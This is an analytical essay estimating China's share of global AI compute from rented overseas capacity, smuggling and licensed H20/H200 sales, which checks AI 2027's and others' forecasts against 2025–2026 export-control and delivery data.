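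King's lower bound is more than four times this total, so most of it has to come from projects without a published chip count. The obvious candidate is Oracle's capacity for ByteDance in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, credit that partnership with making Johor the world's second largest AI hub. If King's 670,000 includes all four deals above, about 520,000 H100e remain, or roughly 208,000 Blackwell chips. At Dean's 1.7 kilowatts per chip, they would need about 350 megawatts. Malaysia has room for that, since SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* lists about 3 gigawatts of data center capacity under construction there.

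The 670,000 figure is not a strict minimum, because it probably depends on one partnership whose size outsiders have to estimate, and some of the chips may still be on order.

Other evidence suggests that Chinese firms rent much more computing power abroad than the reported deals include. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for diverting chips, also rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Nvidia found about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites. If Chinese customers used all of them, they would provide another 190,000 H100e, at the rate of 2.2 H100e per chip that Epoch AI uses for the company's missing hardware.

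ChinaTalk's median of about 1 million H100e already includes an allowance for undiscovered rentals. The Johor project is the biggest variable in its simulation, but the least understood part is the small cloud companies. ChinaTalk heard many accounts of Chinese customers persistently asking these companies for capacity, but doesn't know how many of the companies agreed.

### Can Chinese firms train on rented chips?

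ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can use rented computing abroad on a large scale, because data takes too long to travel between China and the data centers. This objection is weak because, in training, the heavy traffic runs between chips in the same building, and developers only have to send in the data and collect the finished model. A reader commenting on the article makes a similar point and suggests that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are the larger obstacle.

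Chinese companies have apparently found ways around both problems. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Carnegie also reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity in contracts lasting five to seven years, which suggests they planned to rely on that capacity long before the new rule threatened it.

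### Testing AI 2027's rule

Dean's rule counts half of the "rest of the world" category as China's, but none of the computing that American companies own. Oracle's chips in Johor, probably the largest Chinese rental in the world, fall under "rest of the US" and are therefore left out of China's share.

Interpolating evenly between Dean's shares for 2024 and 2027 gives a forecast for the end of 2025, which the later counts can test:

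| Part of world compute, end of 2025 | Dean's method | Later counts |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four (Dean); legal purchases and domestic chips (later counts) | 8.7% | 6.6% |
| Smuggled and rented chips | 3.8% | 6.6% to 8.3% |
| China's used share | 12.5% | 13.2% to 14.9% |

The later counts use Epoch AI's median for smuggling and either King's lower bound or ChinaTalk's median for renting. Dean gave China too little smuggled and rented compute, by about half, but he gave its big companies too much of their own. The two errors nearly cancel. (The first row is a loose comparison, since Dean's figure for the Big Four may already include some smuggled chips.)

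Dean's method fits less well in 2027, when the "rest of the world" shrinks to 5 percent of the total, or 5 million H100e. The 3 gigawatts in Malaysia would hold about 4.4 million H100e if Blackwell chips filled all of it. That would leave only about 0.6 million for Japan, Europe, India and the Gulf, unless American companies own much of the Malaysian capacity. Dean's rule gives China none of the American-owned capacity, even if Chinese firms rent it.

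Chinese use of data centers inside the US looks much smaller in public records. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services* reports that Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 on Amazon's cloud through an intermediary, Yunda Technology. At Tencent's price, that pays for less than one H100e. But the article's cases come from purchasing documents, which private companies don't have to publish.

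### How far the used share exceeds the owned share

Renting adds to China's total but not to the world's. With 1.99 million H100e owned, including Epoch AI's median for smuggling, and a world stock of 20.2 million, the results for the end of 2025 are:

| Rented abroad (H100e) | China's total use | Used share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99M | 9.9% |
| 670,000 (King, lower bound) | 2.66M | 13.2% |
| 1,026,000 (ChinaTalk, median) | 3.02M | 14.9% |
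| 9,000,000 (King, ceiling) | 10.99M | 54.4% |

Renting therefore probably adds three to five percentage points to China's share of global AI compute. The ceiling isn't credible, because it would mean that Chinese firms use more than half of the world's AI compute and rent more than the five largest American developers use together.

King says that renting could be boosting China's compute by more than 60 percent. That fits with adding 670,000 H100e of rentals to the 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to official sales and Huawei, which raises China's share from 5.6 to 9 percent. Including smuggled chips and the smaller Chinese makers brings the starting total to 1.99 million, and the same rentals then add only 34 percent.

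ChinaTalk estimates from demand that Chinese companies need 2.8 million H100e, which gives a rough check on the rental estimates. These companies own 1.99 million, so they would have to rent about 800,000, which is between King's lower bound and ChinaTalk's own median. But if the chips ran at 25 percent of capacity instead of the assumed 20, the companies would need only 2.2 million and would rent about 240,000.

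These shares are for the end of 2025, before the new rule. If BIS enforced the rule strictly and refused every license, Chinese firms could keep only small or exempt rentals. Replacing 670,000 H100e with rentals just under the limit would take almost 900 separate arrangements, so the used share would fall back toward the owned share.

### What cloud companies would have to report

Cloud companies already have records of how much computing Chinese firms rent from them. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what percentage of their compute serves firms headquartered in China, and none would say. Proposals to make cloud companies check and report who their customers are go back at least to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), and the Biden administration proposed such a regulation in January 2024.

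Current measures don't produce a regular total of the computing Chinese firms rent abroad. Under the November rule, exporters are expected to keep records of how foreign data centers screen their customers, including whether a Chinese company owns or controls them. These records should help investigators with individual cases. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Those reports would not cover ordinary rentals.

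A useful report would give the capacity, in H100e, that customers with a Chinese parent company reserve in each data center every quarter. It would need to count capacity rented through resellers such as Yunda under the final customer, and list recommender systems separately to show how much is available for developing AI. Reports from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave would cover most of the capacity in King's upper bound. Getting reports from smaller foreign companies, such as Aolani and Megaspeed, would be harder, though Washington could make reporting a condition of their chip licenses. Oracle's figure for ByteDance would probably determine more of the lower bound than all the other figures combined.

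## Legal chip sales since 2025 and how they changed the forecasts

AI 2027 assumes in a footnote that Chinese companies would legally import about a million weaker chips in the year to mid-2026, totaling 250,000 H100e. Very few seem to have arrived. Since April 2025, Washington has blocked Nvidia's H20, allowed it again, approved the much stronger H200, and tightened its rules on data centers abroad. Meanwhile, Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from buying most of the chips Washington has allowed.

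### The H20 and its replacement

The US government stopped H20 sales to China within days of AI 2027's publication. The new restrictions covered memory speed as well as arithmetic speed, and set the memory threshold at 1.4 terabytes per second. The H20 reaches 4 terabytes per second, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia's Latest AI Chip For China Finds Few Takers*.

Three months later, the administration assured Nvidia that it could sell the H20 to China again (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales.

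Even so, H20 shipments hadn't restarted by mid-September, and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were still waiting for their orders. Nvidia had designed another chip for China, the RTX 6000D, whose memory speed of 1,398 gigabytes per second was just under the new threshold. Bank analysts expected Nvidia to make 1.5 to 2 million of them. But the big Chinese companies found it expensive at about $7,000, because a faster Nvidia gaming card banned by US rules cost less than half as much on the grey market.

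The Cyberspace Administration of China then told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to cancel their RTX 6000D orders, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*. Earlier Chinese guidance had targeted only the H20.

Very few chips therefore fall into AI 2027's category of legal imports. If legal imports were close to zero in the year to mid-2026, China's share of the world stock at that point is about 0.9 percentage points lower than the footnote's figures imply.

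### The H200 decision

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the US government. This was a much bigger concession than allowing H20 sales. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and an H20 as 0.15, so each H200 adds nearly seven times as much compute.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally changed its policy with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, 2026. BIS had previously presumed that it would deny licenses to export advanced chips to China. It now reviews applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Such a chip is therefore worth at most about 1.33 H100e (21,000 ÷ 15,800, the H100's TPP). BIS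 names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of qualifying chips.

The exporter has to meet several conditions:

- Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the company has shipped of that product to customers in the United States.
- Sales to China can't delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American customers.
- The Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers, and the exporter has to list any remote users in China and seven other countries.
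- An independent American laboratory has to test samples from every shipment, in the United States, before it goes to China.

The last condition also lets the US government collect its 25 percent. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China must first enter the United States for testing, and they incur a 25 percent tariff on entry. The tariff took effect on the same day as the rule, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

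Nvidia can sell China at most half as many H200s as it has sold to American customers, so sending a million to China would require 2 million American sales. American customers are moving to newer chips, so the limit will probably stop growing at some point, even if Chinese demand keeps growing.

The rule also keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers outside China. A company like ByteDance could get a license to install H200s at home, where Beijing was discouraging their use, but would probably not get one to install them in Malaysia. I think this mismatch explains much of what happened next.

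Nvidia had also hoped to sell China the B30A, a stronger chip than the H20 from its newer Blackwell generation. Asia Financial put its performance at up to six times the H20's, or about 0.9 H100e, which is close to an H200 on that measure. Washington never agreed to allow Blackwell sales to China. Trump suggested in November 2026 that it might allow them in two or three years, when the chips are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

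Commerce sent Nvidia its proposed license conditions in early 2026, and Nvidia collected edits from its Chinese customers Alibaba and ByteDance, and possibly others, according to a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that it isn't clear whether Commerce adopted any of the edits.

### From license to delivery

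For most of 2026, outsiders had to estimate how many H200s the US had approved for sale to China. On November 19, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the license data in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. The approvals cover December 2025 through May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

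Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, gives the exact total of 879,868 and breaks down some of the largest approvals, including those for the buyers' subsidiaries:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 75,000 | |
| ByteDance | about 75,000 | about 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | about 75,000 |
| Didi | 24,780 | 75,000 |
| Total | about 250,000 | about 225,000 |

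AMD's share of the approvals is surprisingly large, given that almost all of the public discussion has been about the H200. The approvals total 880,000 H100e if every chip is worth one H100e, and 1.17 million if every chip is at the rule's upper limit. The AMD chips could therefore push the true figure somewhat above 880,000.

These are approvals, and the disclosure lists the orders in Mathur's breakdown as not shipped. About ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy H200s by May 2026 but hadn't received any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that exports to the mainland and Hong Kong had so far been "minimal," according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

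ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licenses in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that companies had to keep most of their US-approved chips outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report published by CNA.

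Nvidia's accounts provide a second way to estimate deliveries. The company had assumed no data center revenue from China in its guidance for the quarter that ended on October 25, but it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there, without disclosing how many. Reuters reports that an eight-chip H200 server cost about $900,000 in mainland China at the end of October, three times as much as a year earlier. The earlier price was about $37,500 per chip, including the rest of the server. At that price, $2.4 billion of sales would be 64,000 chips. At $25,000, the top of the range per H100e in the smuggling cases that Epoch AI collected, it would be 96,000.

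So Chinese companies probably received between 60,000 and 100,000 licensed chips, which fits with several companies getting 10,000 each. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the $2.4 billion covers the whole Hopper generation, so some of it may not be for H200s. I use 80,000 H100e below.

More deliveries seem unlikely for now. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its guidance, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She didn't explain why. Jensen Huang, the most vocal advocate of selling to China, had resigned as chief executive five days earlier. International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks* reports that Treasury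 Secretary Scott Bessent didn't expect the H200 policy to change, so the halt isn't the result of a new American ban.

### Did Beijing or the buyers say no?

Few H200s reached China, although Chinese buyers had ordered them. Nvidia, AMD and other sellers wouldn't have sought licenses for 3.4 million chips without customers, and the threefold rise in H200 server prices also suggests that buyers can't get enough chips. Bessent instead blamed a "paucity of orders" from China, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

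The better explanation is that Beijing wouldn't let the chips in. In January, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, was already saying that China was rejecting the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). In July, The Information reported that Chinese officials would permit limited purchases for training models, possibly fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference first.

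This matters for forecasting because Beijing can reverse its position much faster than Huawei can build chips. Reuters' sources say about 600,000 H200s are already in Hong Kong, held there pending permission to enter the mainland.

I am not sure the figure of 600,000 chips is right. At $25,000 each, they would cost $15 billion, about six times what Nvidia says it sold to China in the quarter, and there were hardly any sales before July. The chips might still belong to Nvidia or its distributors and so not count as sales yet. Some might also have come through other dealers, or the sources may be wrong. The license data don't rule the figure out but leave little room for it, since AMD had at least 225,000 of the approvals through May and Nvidia therefore had at most about 655,000.

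If the chips exist, analysts have to decide whether to count them. Epoch AI counts chips as sold on delivery, so chips that Chinese companies have paid for would raise China's owned share even while they sit in a warehouse. I would leave them out until someone can use them. Counting them would add about 1.2 percentage points to China's share of the world stock at the end of 2026, so this choice affects the share more than all the licensed sales so far.

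Adding estimates of legal sales and smuggling could also count some chips twice. Reuters' sources say that small quantities have reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. If Nvidia exports an H200 with a US license and a dealer then brings it into the mainland without Beijing's approval, it is a legal sale in American data, but a reporter in Shenzhen may describe it as smuggled.

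### Grunewald's forecast for 2026

Erich Grunewald, a co-author of the CNAS smuggling estimate, forecast that China would acquire compute equivalent to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 150,000 to 600,000. The forecast assumed large H200 sales, and he called these estimates quite rough.

At the 8-bit rating of 2.5 H100e per B300, his median is 800,000 H100e and the interval runs from 375,000 to 1.5 million. His percentages then give the following amounts:

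| Source | Part of forecast | B300-equivalents | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal H200s | 60% | 192,000 | 480,000 |
| Huawei Ascends made in China | 25% | 80,000 | 200,000 |
| Smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad | 15% | 48,000 | 120,000 |
| Total | 100% | 320,000 | 800,000 |

A B300 should probably be counted as 2.5 H100e, because that makes the Ascend row consistent with SemiAnalysis's forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs for 2026. At 2.5, the row is 200,000 H100e, or about 260,000 910Cs at 0.77 H100e each. At 3.75, the B300's rating in 4-bit arithmetic, the row would be about 390,000 910Cs.

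The largest item in Grunewald's estimate was 480,000 H200s, but only about 80,000 seem to have arrived. His Huawei figure was too low by an even larger amount, because Epoch AI now expects Huawei to make about 870,000 H100e in 2026.

These two errors run in opposite directions, but together they make his estimate too low. Licensed chips and Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei add up to 950,000 H100e, about a fifth more than his median. If smuggling continued at Epoch AI's 2025 rate of 480,000, the total would be 1.43 million, close to the top of his interval. His figure for smuggling was also low, which made sense if companies could buy H200s legally, but they mostly couldn't.

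He expected Washington's concession to work, but he still forecast only a small share of new compute for China. The 800,000 H100e would be less than 3 percent of the 29 million that the world will add in 2026 if recent growth continues, and the top of his interval would be about 5 percent.

Grunewald left out rented chips because nobody in China owns them. He mentioned that Oracle's largest cluster for ByteDance, in Southeast Asia, might reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents (625,000 H100e) by the summer of 2026. That would be more than three quarters of the compute he expected China to acquire that year.

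### What H200 sales do to China's share

Chinese chipmakers are on course to make about 1.1 million H100e in 2026, and smuggling at the 2025 rate would add 480,000, so China would get about 1.58 million without legal sales. Each row of the table adds a different number of licensed chips to this baseline, counting each chip as one H100e.

| Licensed chips in 2026 | China's additions | Share of world additions | Owned share at end of 2026 | US additions ÷ China's |
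|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.58M | 5.4% | 7.3% | 14.3 |
| 80,000 (reported deliveries) | 1.66M | 5.7% | 7.4% | 13.6 |
| 200,000 (Beijing's reported limit) | 1.78M | 6.1% | 7.7% | 12.7 |
| 680,000 (deliveries plus the Hong Kong stock) | 2.26M | 7.8% | 8.6% | 10.0 |
| 880,000 (all US approvals) | 2.46M | 8.5% | 9.0% | 9.2 |
| 3,400,000 (all US requests) | 4.98M | 17.2% | 14.2% | 4.5 |

The table holds world additions at 29 million, so every chip that goes to China leaves one fewer for the rest of the world. China's owned share starts at 9.9 percent, or 1.99 million of the 20.2 million H100e at the end of 2025. The last column assumes the US gets 78 percent of new compute, as it did in the first half of 2026.

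Legal chip deliveries so far have added only 0.3 percentage points to China's share of the year's new compute, less than the uncertainty about any of the other channels. If all the sales the US approved had gone through, they would have added about 3 points and cut the US advantage in new compute from about 14:1 to 9:1.

The share of global AI compute that China owns falls in every realistic case. To hold it at 9.9 percent, Chinese companies would need about 1.3 million H200s this year, nearly 50 percent more than Washington approved. The share rises only in the case where companies get all 3.4 million H200s they asked for. US rules would probably not have allowed that many, because American customers would need to have bought 6.8 million of the same chips.

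Smuggling affects China's share of new compute more than the H200 deliveries do. Without smuggling, the share would be 3.8 percent with no licensed chips and 6.8 percent with all the approved ones. Legal sales may also replace some smuggling, since a company that can buy an H200 legally has less reason to pay a smuggler. If so, legal sales add less to China's share than the table suggests.

The table leaves out renting. The November rule on remote access came too late to change China's used share much in 2026.

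### Legal supply in 2027

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, worth over $35 billion, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. The card performs about as well as the RTX 6000D, which Beijing told Chinese companies to cancel orders for in 2025, but costs $11,400, over 60 percent more.

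The price makes sense compared with the alternatives. A card that needs no license can have a TPP of at most about 4,800, or 0.3 H100e, and costs at least $38,000 per H100e. An H200 on the Chinese grey market costs about $112,500. A Blackwell server costs more than 20 million yuan, or about $150,000 per H100e.

Most of these orders won't be filled. Chinese orders have passed 6 million cards, while Nvidia expects to make no more than 3 million worldwide in 2027. It told partners that they might get only 5 to 10 percent of their requests, and 10 percent of 6 million cards is at most about 180,000 H100e. Commercial deliveries start in the first quarter of 2027, according to the Free Press Journal's *Chinese Tech Firms ByteDance, Alibaba & Tencent Order Over ₹3.3 Lakh Crore*, so they add nothing to China's compute in 2026. Beijing could also block the deliveries, as it did with the RTX 6000D.

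This makes AI 2027's figures for 2027 much harder to reach. Its footnotes project that China will add 5.3 million H100e between mid-2026 and August 2027, of which Chinese makers could supply about 1.8 million on fairly generous assumptions. If Beijing released all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong and Nvidia filled a tenth of the orders for workstation cards, legal imports would come to about 860,000, including the 80,000 licensed chips already delivered. Smugglers would have to bring in the other 2.6 million, at almost five times the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2025. I don't think the 5.3 million total is plausible unless Washington allows sales of Blackwell chips and Beijing lets them in.

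The Institute for Progress's forecast that China will have access to 8.8 million H100e in 2027 was made before Nvidia stopped shipping H200s and BIS restricted renting. Both changes make the forecast look too high, but how much too high depends on how many licenses BIS grants for remote access.

### Has the AI Futures Project revised its figure?

The AI Futures Project doesn't appear to have published a new estimate of China's share of world compute, or to have scored its earlier estimate of 12 percent when it reviewed its 2025 predictions.

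The closest thing to an update is the group's forthcoming work on Chinese power capacity, which Europe 2031 used and which puts China at about 3.5 gigawatts at the start of 2026. AI 2027's footnote implies about 2.1 million H100e in China at that time, so each H100e would draw about 1.7 kilowatts, a reasonable figure for a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips. The newer figure is therefore consistent with the old one and doesn't suggest that the group has lowered its estimate.

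A rough scoring is still possible. For the year to mid-2026, the footnote's figure of 450,000 H100e for smuggling still looks about right, Huawei probably made closer to 720,000 than 800,000, and legal imports were close to zero. Adding these to the footnote's starting figure of 1.5 million gives 2.67 million, or 10.0 percent of the world stock in mid-2026. Including the smaller Chinese chipmakers, which the footnote leaves out, would bring the share to about 10.7 percent.

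The April 2025 forecast came close despite predating the H200 decision, mainly because Beijing kept that decision from having much effect. However, this comparison takes the starting figure as given, and China's official total for mid-2025 was only about half as large.
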